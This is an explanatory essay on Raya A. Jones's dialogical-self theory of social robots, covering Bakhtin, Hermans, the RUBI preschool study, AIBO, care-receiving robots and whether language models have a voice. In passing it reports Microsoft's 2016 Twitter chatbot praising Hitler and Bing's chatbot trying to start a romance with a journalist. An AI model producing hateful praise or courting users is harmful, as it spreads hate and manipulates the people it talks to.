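# Raya A. Jones on robots and the dialogical self

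## The theory of the self that Jones brings to robotics

Engineers build social robots to deal with people face to face, as companions, carers or classroom helpers. In *What makes a robot 'social'?*, the psychologist Raya A. Jones (2017) argues that to be social in the full sense, a robot would have to take part in dialogue of its own accord, as someone with a point of view. She held that robots had so far entered the space where people make meaning together, but only in human imagination.

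Jones is a Reader in Social Sciences at Cardiff University. According to The Conversation, she received her doctorate there in 1996 and has worked there since 1997 on Jungian, dialogical and social constructionist approaches to the self. She develops her account of robots in her book *Personhood and Social Robotics* (2016), an article from 2013, two articles from 2017, the 2018 handbook chapter *Human-Robot Relationships*, and *Projective anthropomorphism as a dialogue with ourselves* (2022).

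Jones treats human consciousness as dialogical throughout. She takes the idea from Mikhail Bakhtin, a Russian literary theorist, and from the psychologists who followed him, including Hubert Hermans, a Dutch psychologist who turned Bakhtin's thoughts about novels into a theory of the self.

### Utterance, voice and the "voiceless thing"

Bakhtin's basic unit is the utterance, which can be a one-word reply or a whole novel, as Jones (2017) explains in *Towards Dialogic Epistemology*. Other people's earlier utterances and later responses mark its boundaries. Silence also counts as an utterance if it answers something and draws a reaction. On this view, a sentence that nobody responds to is not an utterance. No utterance happens twice, because every response is a new event.

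Hermans (2018), in *Dialogische Selbsttheorie*, uses an example to show that dialogue needs at least two positions to speak from. Two people each say "Life is beautiful". A logician treats this as one proposition, repeated, but for Bakhtin the second speaker is agreeing with the first, because a different person says the words in reply, from a different position. If the second speaker says "Life is not beautiful" instead, the logician sees a negation and Bakhtin sees two people disagreeing.

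Bakhtin uses "voice" to mean, roughly, a place to speak from, a particular orientation to the world that others can hear and answer. A voice needs no sound, so a character in a novel or even a text can have one. Jones looks for a text's voice in what it responds to, what effect it is meant to have on readers and whether it has that effect. She tried this on a 2010 paper by the roboticists Takeno and Akimoto, *Mental Pain in the Mind of a Robot*. They had trained a simple robot to move forward at green, stop at red and swing back and forth when it met an unknown colour, black. They claimed that the swinging proved engineers can reproduce mental pain.

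Jones disagreed at once, since a machine with fixed responses to colours holds no conflicting beliefs that could trouble it. While she merely disagreed, she saw the paper as a means of expressing its writers' opinions. For her, it acquired a voice when she asked how it persuaded and found that it did so by omission. The roboticists had ignored the difference between physical and emotional pain. They had also borrowed Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash) without its central postulate, the drive to reduce the discomfort. This broad sense of "voice" is in tension with the stricter one that Jones applies to robots, where having a voice means being someone with a point of view.

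Jones most directly applies to robots Bakhtin's contrast between two ways of knowing. In monologic knowledge, a single subject contemplates and expounds, and facing that subject "there is only a voiceless thing". In dialogic knowledge, the knower acknowledges a second subject. Bakhtin wrote that we can know a human being as a thing too, as a doctor does when reading a blood test, so the contrast does not simply divide people from objects. Jones uses it to criticize her own colleagues. Researchers who treat an interview as a vehicle for the participant's voice, she argues, have made the interview itself voiceless, because a vehicle only carries what somebody puts in it.

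Bakhtin developed much of this in his study of Dostoevsky, whose novels he called polyphonic, after music in which several independent melodies sound together. Hermans (2001) summarizes the idea in *The Dialogical Self*. Raskolnikov, Myshkin and Ivan Karamazov each author their own view of the world rather than voicing Dostoevsky's, and he does not claim the last word over them. In *The Double*, a private thought of the hero, Golyadkin, turns into a second character who can argue with him face to face. Bakhtin noticed that Dostoevsky constantly did this kind of thing, setting the contradictions and stages of one person's life side by side, as if in space rather than in time. Hermans built his theory on this way of turning an inner conflict into a conversation between two speakers.

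### From James's I and Me to many I-positions

Hermans begins with the American psychologist William James, who in 1890 divided the self into an I and a Me. The I is the self as knower. It has a sense of staying the same through time and of being distinct from other people, and it accepts or rejects thoughts as its own. The Me is the self as known. It extends well beyond the body to include everything a man can call his, from his wife, children and ancestors to his "yacht and bank-account". Hermans adds that, by the same reasoning, it also includes "my enemy".

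James also saw that the parts of the Me compete. He would gladly have been a millionaire and a saint, a philosopher and a lady-killer, but he could become one only by more or less suppressing the rest. He still believed that a single I holds the whole together. In 1992 Hermans and his colleagues Harry Kempen and Rens van Loon loosened this unity, describing the self as a "dynamic multiplicity of relatively autonomous I-positions". An I-position is a standpoint from which a person speaks and feels. The I moves between these positions as situations change, and can give each one a voice and its own story. From one position it can agree with, misunderstand or make fun of itself in another.

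Hermans still gives the self some unity. My wife and my children belong together in the self because both are mine, even though they are different voices. This does not obviously get rid of the central I, since something still has to move between positions and lend them voices.

Some positions are internal: I as a mother, I as my parents' child, I as a lover of classical music. The external ones are other people, as they exist within the self. Hermans distinguishes the actual other, who is outside the self, from this imagined other. Conflicts can arise between two internal positions, as when a sociable person disapproves of her own ambition at work, or between an internal position and an external one. Hermans's example of the second kind is someone who wants to plan optimistically while the voice of her mother, within her, keeps criticising.

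According to Hermans, another person becomes a position in my self when I imagine them as a place from which to look at the world and back at myself, and I can then occupy that place. He distinguishes this from what the sociologist and philosopher G. H. Mead called taking the role of the other, which Hermans understands as adopting the other's actual perspective. The perspective I construct may be wrong, and I can check it by talking to the person. There may not even be an actual person behind it, so a robot could, in principle, be a position in the self.

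In an invented example, Maria is offered a better job in another city. As an engineer she wants it, but as a daughter she is uneasy about going. She imagines her father saying that people who move for money always regret it. He said this only once, about a cousin, twenty years ago, but she has heard it in her head for years. She argues back, and for a minute she sees herself as she thinks he would, as restless and a little greedy. Two internal positions, engineer and daughter, and an external one, her father, are now in conversation. That evening she phones him and he tells her to take the job. The call corrects her beliefs about her actual father, but it may do much less to quieten the father in her self.

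Hermans reports a similar real case. He and the psychologist Els Hermans-Jansen worked for a year with a 38-year-old man he calls Richard, who remembered his father and grandfather describing him as a "nothing" and a "weak boy". Two internal positions made things worse: a perfectionist that told Richard he was failing, and a dreamer that offered him refuge. The bigger the dreams grew, the more contemptuous the perfectionist became. The therapists encouraged activities too modest for the perfectionist to bother with, such as running, cycling and watching birds with friends. Richard felt some relief, which he connected with the therapists' acceptance of him, and in time he adopted this attitude himself in a new position, "I as accepting myself". This is a single case reported by the theory's founder, who was also one of the therapists, so it is better evidence that the theory's vocabulary can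 describe a life than that selves work this way.

Jones draws on the social psychologist Ivana Marková's concept of dialogicality, the mental capacity to conceive, create and communicate about social reality in terms of self and other. Jones takes this to mean adopting a personal stance and having others recognise it as a stance. She borrows the term dialogical action from the philosopher Charles Taylor for the shared activity in which someone becomes an "I" with a position of their own. She remarks that a two-year-old has yet to grow into it, and that adults help by putting the child's supposed intentions into words.

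### Borrowing from a literary theorist

Jones acknowledges that social scientists "paradoxically depart from Bakhtin when recruiting him into the social sciences". Unlike him, they work with a concept of a person. Bakhtin put the utterance first, and he wrote that the combination of "I and another" in literature's images of people is "not a concept of a person". He warned readers against confusing the author they imagine from the page with the human being who wrote it, and he thought the contradictions of capitalism had made the polyphonic novel possible. On their own, these claims about a kind of book give no reason to think that a mind has the same structure.

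Hermans accepts that Bakhtin "was no psychologist" and uses the polyphonic novel as a metaphor. Borrowing from Bakhtin does have some basis. In both of her 2017 articles, Jones quotes notes from 1961 in which he called human life itself dialogic, and in the same notes he went on to write, "To live means to participate in dialogue". She counts herself among those who take a small amount of Bakhtin and apply it to their own concerns. But dialogical self theory still has to be supported as psychology by evidence about people, and Bakhtin's reputation cannot replace that evidence.

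Other psychologists complain that Hermans took too little from Bakhtin. Jones cites a 2011 article by James Cresswell and Cor Baerveldt, who proposed that Bakhtin wanted a theory of the self that addresses life "as it is lived in its embodied richness". Cresswell had already argued the point at length in his doctoral thesis, *Speech Genres and Experience* (2010). He reads Hermans as treating the self as a construction out of stories that its various personae exchange. Cresswell argues that this misses immediate experience, such as disgust, awe or a commitment to somebody that one cannot shrug off.

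Cresswell's example comes from Bakhtin's other favourite novelist, Rabelais, whose giants drown people in urine. Readers feel revulsion without first reflecting on it. The revulsion is bodily but also social, because people learn such reactions with others. They learn what it is to frown by frowning with others, and what it is to grieve by crying with others. On this view, the exchange of voices rests on a shared way of living and feeling.

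The criticism has force, although Hermans insists in his 2001 article that the self is embodied and always located in space and time. Locating the self does not explain what it feels. Maria is uneasy about leaving before any character in her puts the unease into words, and the language of positions does little to explain it. Jones partly agrees with the critics. She accepts that Bakhtin's work shows an interest in lived experience but thinks it debatable whether he meant to found a psychology on it. If Cresswell is right, the standard for robots is presumably higher, since a machine could exchange remarks with people without sharing in the bodily life that makes those remarks matter.

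### The relational turn

Jones had already brought questions about the self to robotics in *Relationalism through Social Robotics* (2013). She used the phrase "nascent relational turn" for the growing interest in relationships among researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI), the field that studies and designs how people and robots deal with each other. As Jones later described it, robots were spreading into everyday settings and raising questions about long-term relationships with them. Researchers responded by studying users' subjective experience, social and cultural influences on how people perceive robots, and public concerns.

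In the 2013 article she contrasted this turn with an earlier one in social psychology, which had gone through a paradigm shift associated with the idea of a relational self during the 1990s, the decade in which Hermans launched his theory. The roboticists' new interest was not an equivalent shift. She argued that their picture of the human-robot relationship reproduced the dominant way of theorising about the self, which she called the "I-You-Me" model, along with its biases. Like social constructionists, who hold that people construct the self in their dealings with one another, the roboticists consistently favoured "interactionist" standpoints, which focus on what passes between the parties, over "individualistic" ones, which focus on what happens within each of them.

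Jones suggested that a group of perspectives she classed as "ecological relationalism" might compensate for the limits of the whole interactionist-individualistic dimension, and she considered what this would mean for theories of subjectivity. She did not propose a return to the individual. In 2017 she drew on the ecological psychology of James Gibson, who studied the opportunities for action that an environment offers a particular creature, to identify the level at which dialogicality enters social interaction.

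## Whether a robot can take part in dialogue

In a 2003 survey, Fong and colleagues listed the minimum standard for calling a robot social as an open question, and Jones found it still open in 2017. In *What makes a robot 'social'?* she considers three things that might settle the question, but none satisfies her.

Jones does not consider it an interaction when a person reacts to a robot as if it were social, however powerful the illusion, though such reactions might be a reason to call the robot social. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, for example, had to fight an urge to treat a robot called Cog as a person.

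Remote control produces a better imitation. Straub (2016) put an android copy of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro in an Austrian café. Visitors behaved differently even when it only turned its head towards them. When an operator made it fully interactive, visitors seemed to treat the android as having its own identity and to forget about the operator. Jones accepts that such tricks help designers work out what to build, but they are poor evidence of how a machine enters a social setting, because the visitors are interacting with a hidden person.

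Dominey and Warneken (2011) built an autonomous robot arm, with no hidden person controlling it, that took turns with a human partner at placing the pieces of a wooden puzzle. They presented this as proof that engineers can put the human capacity for shared intentions into a machine. Jones cites critics who replied that the two researchers had looked for what makes cooperation possible, when they should have asked what makes an act social. She follows G. H. Mead, who held that the parts of a social act make sense only as parts of the whole. Two people making eye contact, for example, are doing more than each looking at the other. A researcher can record a conversation, but Jones writes that the dialogical space between the speakers is "unobservable and unanalysable". This is awkward for her, since it leaves no obvious way to check whether a robot has entered that space.

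Jones proposes that a robot will be truly social only if it "autonomously and inescapably partakes in dialogical action". She does not say what else a robot might need. "Autonomously" rules out a robot controlled by an operator. She does not explain "inescapably", but it probably comes from Charles Taylor, whom she cites for the view that human beings exist inescapably in a space of ethical questions. A person cannot opt out of having a position, because other people will treat even silence as one. Jones declines to speculate about how a future machine could meet the condition. She is more interested in why roboticists and sociologists leave it out.

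### RUBI, Greg and the toy pizza

Jones builds her case on an episode described in *When a robot is social* (Alač, Movellan and Tanaka, 2011). RUBI was a plump robot about three feet tall, dressed in yellow cloth, with a touch screen and cameras for eyes. Javier Movellan's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, was developing it in a preschool classroom. In one game, a child put a toy in RUBI's right hand, a sensor identified it, and the robot thanked the child and showed a picture of the toy.

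That day the batteries were too weak to start RUBI's computers, so the team used the visit to practise the game. The teacher and the principal investigator (evidently Movellan, since the teacher calls him "Javi") sat on the floor showing toy toast and pizza to two girls. RUBI stood forgotten behind the investigator. Greg, who had just turned two, came in, glanced at the robot and reached for the pizza in the teacher's hand. She asked whether he wanted it, and he let go and looked at RUBI again. She passed the pizza to the investigator. Greg took it from him, ignored the teacher's prompt to say thank you, and moved towards the robot. The investigator leaned over and waved RUBI's hand. Greg gave RUBI the pizza, and the investigator said "Thank you!" in a high-pitched voice.

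Alač and colleagues ask who is talking in this scene, which nobody had planned. The investigator moved the hand, but he was following Greg's gaze, and Greg was drawing on earlier visits when RUBI had worked. They conclude that everyone's actions together turned the robot from an object into an actor, and that this "is not a metaphoric process". They write that "the robot is in fact social", although its social character does not lie only in its body or programming.

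They support this with a second episode, in which the team tried to remove its own influence. The investigator sat between two small, almost identical robots and pretended to read a children's book. One robot stayed still, while a hidden operator made the other move and giggle. A girl called Philana pointed at a robot and said "Look", but he kept his eyes on the book. Gradually the children began to ignore the robots too, although one girl still glanced over whenever the robot moved, and another watched it from behind the investigator's back. Eventually they left the room. The adults' behaviour seems to explain why the children lost interest in a moving robot after staying interested in a dead one. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on two sessions with different robots. The investigator also admitted that staying out was itself an intervention, because he had in effect taught the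 children to ignore the robots.

Jones reads this work in light of actor-network theory, an approach to studying science and technology associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour. In this theory, anything that changes what happens can be an actor, so the world is not divided into subjects that act and objects that they act upon. Latour's example is the speed bump, or "sleeping policeman", which slows drivers as an officer would, without looking like one or intending anything. Jones accepts that RUBI was an agent in this sense, since the children did things that they would not have done without it. But a speed bump is also an agent in this sense, so we learn nothing special about robots from the fact that RUBI was one. She adds that Greg did nothing with RUBI that he could not have done with a doll.

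Jones sees the classroom scene as three people dealing with one another through a prop. Greg seizes something that the adults seem to care about. The investigator follows him and joins in as a puppeteer, which lets the investigator keep control of the thing Greg is interested in. The teacher keeps her power by putting Greg's intentions into words. RUBI is at the centre of the interaction but "has no say whatsoever". Jones argues that the game did not give RUBI a point of view, just as it did not turn the toy into a real pizza.

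Jones concedes that a transcript is weak evidence for this, since she could not hear the tone of voice or see whether Greg was smiling. In her account, the teacher says "Thank you" first and the investigator joins in, but Alač and colleagues, who had the video, say the teacher followed him. The order matters little in itself, but an interpretation of who holds power from moment to moment depends on details like this.

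Another incident from the same project gives Jones stronger support. When a robot called QRIO fell over, some of the children cried, and the researchers advised the teachers to explain that it could not be damaged. The teachers instead used the robot to teach the children how to treat people, telling them to be careful so that they would not learn that pushing others over is acceptable.

### How one act opens the next

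Jones explains how a switched-off machine came to seem social using James Gibson's concept of affordances, or opportunities for action. For example, anybody who can reach RUBI's movable hand can wave it. Other psychologists added opportunities that depend on culture, such as using a doll for make-believe. Jones adds that people's actions create opportunities too. Greg's look gave the investigator something to respond to. By waving the robot's hand, the investigator made the robot a shared focus of attention and gave Greg somebody to give the pizza to. When Greg gave it, he created an opportunity for a thank-you. Jones calls this chain of affordances "autopoietic", or self-creating, and insists that the people's actions, rather than the objects, made dialogue possible.

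This is plainly right for a robot with flat batteries, but less clear for one that moves by itself. When Dominey and Warneken's robot arm placed a piece of the puzzle, it too gave its partner an occasion for the next move. The chain of affordances explains how an exchange builds up, but Jones still needs her criterion to exclude an autonomous robot from the exchange.

### Whether Jones assumes her conclusion

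Jones states as a premise that robots cannot be authentic social agents without dialogicality. Readers who reject this premise can still see RUBI as a participant rather than a prop, so the episode illustrates her criterion without giving much reason to adopt it. She also appeals to ordinary language, saying that it still feels unnatural to attribute agency to a robot. But she cites a study of American households that gave their robot vacuum cleaners names and personalities, so ordinary language may not reliably support her view.

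Jones's pizza comparison also has a weakness. Pretending cannot make plastic edible, but a banknote is money only because people treat it as money, and Alač's side could say that being social is more like being money. Jones could answer that treating a banknote as money does not give it opinions. Both would be right, because Alač uses "social" to mean having a part in a joint activity, while for Jones being social requires a point of view.

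Alač and colleagues also deny that RUBI was simply a puppet. Audiences understand that somebody works a puppet, but the roboticists operated their robots from behind a one-way screen and, as far as Alač observed, never told the children afterwards. Greg had also met RUBI when it was working, which is a good explanation of why he offered it the pizza. But if hidden adults had produced some of RUBI's earlier behaviour, some of the responses he had learned to expect came from people.

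The same study supports Jones better than her own use of it suggests. Greg barely speaks, and the teacher speaks for him much as the investigator speaks for RUBI. On a strict reading of Jones's criterion, he is not yet a full participant in dialogue either. But the teacher can misread Greg. She apparently thinks he is interested in the investigator, and he corrects her by grabbing the pizza and heading for the robot. Nobody could have misread RUBI that day, because nothing in the robot would have conflicted with any wish the investigator gave it.

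Alač was in the room filming and did not respond to the children, who came to treat her "as a non-person". If social standing came entirely from other people's behaviour, she would have lost hers just as the giggling robot did. But she still had her own view of what was going on, which she later published.

### Being heard and taking a stance

In her other 2017 article, *Towards Dialogic Epistemology*, Jones requires much less for something to have a voice. There, a text needs only somebody to respond to it. Readers partly create the author whose voice they hear, and Jones writes of her own text, "My words are no longer me."

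By this account, RUBI should have a voice in the preschool. The investigator says "Thank you!" on the robot's behalf, and the children keep putting toys in its hand. Within the game, they are responding to RUBI as the speaker. Yet in the robot article Jones writes that "the voice (literally and figuratively) is the adult's", and treats RUBI as a voiceless thing however people respond.

The two articles are easier to reconcile if we distinguish being heard as a voice from taking a stance and answering for it. An audience can hear a text, a doll or a robot as a voice, but answering for a stance requires someone who holds a position and whom others can hold to it. Jones comes close to this distinction when she notes that Bakhtin's "answerability" belongs to utterances, which answer something and invite an answer, whereas the English word suggests a person responsible for their actions. She does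 not use this point to reconcile the two articles.

The distinction removes most of the conflict but creates two difficulties for her. It makes "voiceless" too strong a word for RUBI, which was heard but had no stance. It also means that people's responses, though easiest to observe, can never show that a robot has met her criterion. She had already noticed a case of this kind. She remarks that self-descriptions found online might now come from machines, and mentions the "teen girl" chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and deleted after it began praising Hitler. "But there is always a living human being who responds," she adds. That response means the words were heard, but it doesn't show whether their source has taken a stance.

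### Whether language models have a voice

With RUBI, Jones could always identify the person whose voice it was. That part of her case is now dated, because a present-day chatbot composes its answers without a human operator, and the same kind of model can run a robot. Her definition of a social robot excludes programs without bodies, but her criterion does not mention a body, which raises the question of whether a language model could meet it. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out the difficulty of denying that a model's words are its own. If they belong to somebody else, "it is not clear whose words they are", since Google searches could not find many of the most striking phrases anywhere on the internet.

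Matusov, Smith and Shugurova (2023), in *Does ChatGPT4 have a dialogical self?*, put that question to the model. They had already tried three times to provoke it into revealing a position of its own, and it had rejected their claims. Eugene Matusov, a professor of education, then decided to treat ChatGPT4 as a partner and co-author, and the published article lists it as one. In a single chat between 19 June and 10 July 2023, he asked it to comment on the team's hypotheses. He also asked for advice about a student who objected to a compulsory course and wanted an A without attending. ChatGPT4 suggested talking to her, perhaps offering her an independent project, and consulting colleagues, a reply in which Matusov counted six positions.

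Matusov then asked whether these positions were voices or only viewpoints. He proposed that someone with a voice believes in a position, defends it and risks their reputation on it, while a viewpoint is a coherent piece of discourse whose producer could just as easily generate the opposite. ChatGPT4 agreed that it had produced viewpoints. Matusov concluded that it has no dialogical self, only a "discursive self" made up of impersonal "it-positions". Hermans had used "it-positions" slightly differently, for example for a compulsion that a person disowns by saying that it just happens to them. In Matusov's view, disowning a position is also a way of taking a stance, and ChatGPT4 does not even disown its positions.

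The chat cannot support this conclusion. Matusov supplied the distinction and invited the model to agree with it. He acknowledged during the chat that the model's words were the only evidence and that its designers might have shaped them. More seriously, he argues that no one can distinguish a personal position from an impersonal one by analysing a text, because the difference lies in the living body of whoever produced it. In his view, pain, desire and concern begin in a body, and a model has no body. If he is right, three weeks of conversation could not have answered his question, and the conclusion rests almost entirely on the claim about bodies.

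Other parts of the study describe ChatGPT4 as it was in 2023. Olga Shugurova argued that it could not be dialogical because it responded only when prompted, and Matusov relied on its answer that it remembered nothing from one chat to the next. Chatbots have since gained memory between conversations, and AI agents can work for hours after a single instruction. Matusov suspected that the designers had disabled memory, probably because of liability, and he mentions that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to start a romance with a journalist earlier that year.

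Mark Smith's contribution to the same article is in tension with the idea that the model would argue any position just as readily. He complains that it keeps to a civil middle ground and may try to change the subject when challenged. He attributes this to its designers, who in a way resemble the hidden operator. But designers shape a model's tendencies in advance and do not choose its sentences, so they do not speak through it as the investigator spoke through RUBI.

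Recent work reaches a similar conclusion. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) describes a model as creating its position together with its users during a conversation, which is close to Alač's view of RUBI. But it holds that models fail key aspects of having a position, because "they have only read" and, without commitment, have nothing at stake. *Dialog-IA* asks whether AI can be a legitimate interlocutor when its understanding of context is simulated. That test doesn't quite suit Jones's purposes, since a model could understand a conversation and still have no stake in it.

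*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls language models polyphonic because many internal pathways lie behind what looks like a single voice. Unlike Dostoevsky's characters, these pathways have no views of their own, so this kind of polyphony gives no reason to think a model has I-positions.

Being able to argue the opposite does not settle the question either. A barrister can argue either side of a case, but she also has convictions that she cannot drop on request, and she can lose her career for lying in court. Those two conditions are one way to make Jones's "inescapably" more definite. Current models partly meet the first, since training gives them some refusals that hold up under a good deal of pressure. What they could lose is less clear. A company can retrain or withdraw a model that lies, but this harms the model only if it has a stake in what happens to it. Matusov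 thinks having such a stake requires a living body, while Jones does not say what it requires.

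## How a robot could become an "other" within a person's self

In Hermans's theory, the "others" in a self are imagined, so a robot can matter in somebody's inner life without having a point of view of its own. Jones raises this possibility in one sentence about companion robots for children. Her example is iPal, which Avatar Mind launched in 2016, promising that it would be "your child's best friend".

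Jones writes that a robot would become a "significant other" for a child only if the child came to experience its voice as different from the voices of the people the child regularly deals with. In that way, the robot would enter the workings of the child's dialogical self. She uses "voice" here to mean a "position of consciousness", so an unusual sound or accent would not be enough.

Jones states a necessary condition, but a robot could meet it without becoming significant. A navigation system may sound unlike anyone else in the driver's life, but few drivers care what it thinks of them. Elsewhere in the article, she says that if a robot mattered to people socially, they would care whether it liked them, feel rude if they didn't thank it and take offence if it was rude to them. She does not combine the two passages, but together they suggest that the child must find the robot's voice both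 distinct and important.

In an invented example, two seven-year-olds, Leah and Tom, have the same talking robot at home. Leah's parents use it for reminders, and it tells her to brush her teeth in words they typed. One night at her grandmother's, she considers not brushing them. She hears her mother in her head and replies, "Just this once." Tom tells his robot stories, and it keeps asking why the characters don't go home, which nobody else in the family asks. Months later, he is drawing a knight in a cave while the robot is switched off in another room. He thinks it will want to know why the knight doesn't go home, and decides the knight has lost his horse.

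Tom has briefly looked at his own story from where he imagines the robot to be, so his robot meets Jones's condition. Leah's does not, because she hears it as a messenger for her parents. Tom's robot doesn't need to understand his stories to meet the condition, and an imaginary friend could meet it too. We therefore learn something about Tom when his robot meets it, but very little about the machine. It is also hard to observe whether a robot meets the condition, since a visitor would see both children talking to robots.

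### The robot dog and the stuffed dog

Jones draws on a study of Sony's robot dog AIBO, which the researchers first described in a short conference report. In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues observed eighty children, half aged 34 to 50 months and half 58 to 74 months. Each child spent about 45 minutes playing with AIBO and a plush dog of roughly the same size, and half the children met the plush dog first. While the children played, an interviewer asked them questions such as whether the dog could feel happy or be their friend, and whether it was all right to hit it.

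The children gave similar answers about the two dogs. On average, 66% attributed mental states to AIBO and 64% to the plush dog. For questions about friendship and companionship, the figures were 76% for AIBO and 82% for the plush dog. But the children behaved very differently with the two dogs, as counts of each behaviour show.

| What the children did | AIBO | Plush dog |
|---|---|---|
| Showed affection | 294 | 310 |
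| Explored it | 221 | 150 |
| Startled or drew back | 143 | 1 |
| Tried to get it to respond in kind | 683 | 180 |
| Mistreated it | 39 | 184 |
| Moved it or made sounds for it | 20 | 207 |

The report also gives the figure of 683 as 668, and its categories do not add up exactly to its totals, but these discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison.

When children wanted the plush dog to fetch a toy, they picked it up and hopped it across the floor. With AIBO, a child would put a ball in front of it, say "Kick it!" and expect it to act. The children largely left the dog's part to the robot. This is the closest the study comes to Jones's condition, but it falls short because a child waiting for a kick only has to expect the robot to move by itself. The researchers did not examine whether the children distinguished AIBO's point of view from their parents', or whether they thought about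 AIBO afterwards.

In the interviews, children were also just as ready to befriend the plush dog as the robot, so asking them whether a robot is their friend would not settle the matter. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the questions were at fault. They suggest that asking whether AIBO is alive or not alive may be like showing people something orange and asking whether it is red or yellow. They think robot pets may belong to a new category, for which English does not yet have good words.

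Strong feeling is not a reliable sign either. Kahn and colleagues point out that people may cry when a car they have owned for decades goes to the junkyard. Jones mentions American soldiers who held funerals for broken military robots that had helped to keep them alive, but a soldier can mourn a robot without ever having imagined what it thought of him. Jones argues that people can become attached to a machine even if it cannot reciprocate.

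### Robots that need teaching

Fumihide Tanaka, who helped set up the preschool project with RUBI, later built robots that depend on children. During that preschool project, toddlers had tried to put a blanket over the robot QRIO when its battery ran low and it lay down. Tanaka had been a research engineer at Sony, according to CNN (2018), and he noticed that most educational robots acted as teachers or caregivers. In 2009 he proposed a "care-receiving robot" that children would look after and teach, learning something themselves by doing so.

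Tanaka, Matsuzoe and Takahashi (2012), in *Supporting and Expanding Childhood Education by Robotics*, describe two experiments at an English school for children in Tsukuba, Japan. In the first, a small humanoid robot called NAO joined lessons for three- to five-year-olds. A hidden operator made one version answer every question correctly and another answer every one wrongly. The children helped the version that was always wrong much more, most often by touching it.

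The second experiment tested whether children learned from helping the robot. An experimenter found four English verbs that each child did not know, and taught two with word cards and two with NAO. The robot kept miming the verb wrongly, and the child moved its arms to show it the right movement. After ten minutes of free play, the children remembered significantly more of the verbs they had taught the robot than of those they had learned from cards. Shizuko Matsuzoe (2014), in a thesis on the design of care-receiving robots, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with seventeen children aged three to six and verbs such as "sweep" and "brush". The result does not show that teaching the robot helped the children remember, because there were so few of them and the robot was probably more exciting than a card.

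For Jones's purposes, why the children taught the robot is more interesting than the verbs. Matsuzoe cites developmental research suggesting that children teach when they notice somebody knows less than they do. If that happened here, a child correcting NAO was distinguishing what the robot took "sweep" to mean from what she and the teacher meant by it, and so saw the robot as having a position that nobody else in the room shared. But that position was only a wrong answer, which vanished once she corrected it, whereas Tom's robot has a characteristic question that he can apply to new stories.

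In *If it's not broken, don't fix it?*, Jones (2016) favours the idea of a care-receiving robot but is less satisfied with how Tanaka's team tested it. She argues that researchers need a framework that takes account of how children develop, what their culture regards as good development and why some research gets priority. She is also cautious about the robot's power to attract care, which Tanaka attributed to its small humanoid design, observing that only some of the children cared for the robot, and only some of the time.

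Counts of helpful acts and vocabulary scores cannot show whether a child answered the robot in thought after going home. Boredom is also a practical obstacle, since users of commercial robots in early long-term studies typically lost interest after less than ten hours in total. A father whose voice stays with his son for decades has had far more time to make an impression.

### When a gadget gives the orders

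A robot could change a child's relationships without becoming a significant other. Jones's example is a litter bin that runs after children and urges them to pick up their litter. She writes that this sounds like a good idea, but that getting children to comply with a robot is different from teaching them to obey their parents. Such gadgets might shift power within the family, which would change the setting in which children become selves.

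She does not spell out how this would happen, but it may happen when people lose exchanges like the one between Greg and his teacher. A father who says "pick that up" may have to explain why, put up with a complaint and perhaps give in. If the bin gives the instruction instead, he and his child no longer have that small argument. This could happen to Leah, who hears only her parents in her robot.

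Matsuzoe mentions a similar bin, possibly the same one, as an example of a robot that attracts help by being weak. The bin has wheels but no arms, so it cannot pick anything up. A child might hear a request for help where Jones hears an order. Jones has no observations of families living with such a machine and says only that it could have these effects.

### The robot that people already know

Most people hear about robots long before they live with one. In *Archaic man meets a marvellous automaton*, Jones (2017) discusses what she calls the semiotic robot, the robot of talk and stories, whose meanings go beyond those of any actual machine. She likens the word "robot" to a centre of gravity that draws different narratives towards it. Her hypothesis, which has a chapter in her 2016 book, is that people's talk and storytelling come first and gradually settle into a stock figure, the humanoid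 robot. She considers separately, in her work on projection, whether that figure also has a source in the unconscious.

The earliest android Jones could find is in a Taoist book compiled around 350 BC. An inventor called Yen Shih shows King Mu an artificial man that sings and dances. When it flirts with the ladies of the court, the king is ready to have Yen Shih executed, and the terrified inventor pulls it apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The historian Joseph Needham read the tale as expressing faith in natural explanations, in which neither people nor the universe need a conscious controller.

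In Jewish folklore, the golem is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life by magic, often to protect his people. It has no soul, because only God can give one, and its creation ends in disaster. The golem is a warning, while the artificial man of the other tradition vindicates natural explanation. For this reason, Jones resists treating the image's long history as the history of one idea.

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which artificial workers revolt. His brother suggested the name, from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. Isaac Asimov, who coined the word "robotics", disliked such stories and imagined rational machines governing people kindly. Jones remarks that if Čapek had wanted to write about benevolent rulers, his brother probably would not have suggested calling them robots. Japan adopted the word without its association with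 serfdom and connected it to a tradition of mechanical and religious puppets.

People form attitudes from these stories towards machines they have never met. Jones cites a 2014 poll of 2,000 people in Britain in which 17% said they would be willing to have sex with an android. The poll was reported under a headline about how a third of Britons feared the rise of robots. Her remark that robots had entered dialogue "only in human imagination" is therefore less dismissive than it sounds, because a person could in principle argue in her head with a robot she knows only from a novel.

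But imagining a companion does not always produce a second voice. In Ovid's version of the Pygmalion story, a sculptor falls in love with his statue, talks to it, brings it presents and thinks it returns his kisses. Some roboticists cite the myth as an early example of empathy between people and artificial creatures. Jones objects that the statue has no voice, even after Venus brings it to life, and merely embodies what its maker wanted in a woman. It could not be a significant other under her condition for children's robots, because the only voice Pygmalion hears is his own.

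### What parents read first

In 2018 Jones examined how web pages present robots for children. She closely read examples from company sites, news articles and blogs rather than doing a statistical survey, and returned to some pages as they changed. She was interested in "apperception", the way people make sense of something new by fitting it into ideas they already have, in this case about machines, children and good parenting.

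Jones compared the web pages with a 2010 journal debate about "robot nannies" among 29 specialists in robotics or child development. The specialists disagreed about a shared question, so a reader could see where each stood. The web pages were not connected in this way; a search engine listed them side by side, and their writers seldom answered one another. An April Fool's story about a drone leading preschool children across a street looked much like real news.

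Companies also changed how they described their robots. In 2005 the electronics firm NEC advertised a "Childcare Robot", but after critics warned that such robots could damage children's attachment to their carers, manufacturers began to prefer "companion" or "home robot". Avatar Mind had claimed that iPal "is happy when your child is happy", which presented the robot to parents as having a point of view before it had spoken to their child. Within a year, Jones could find that line only in other people's articles.

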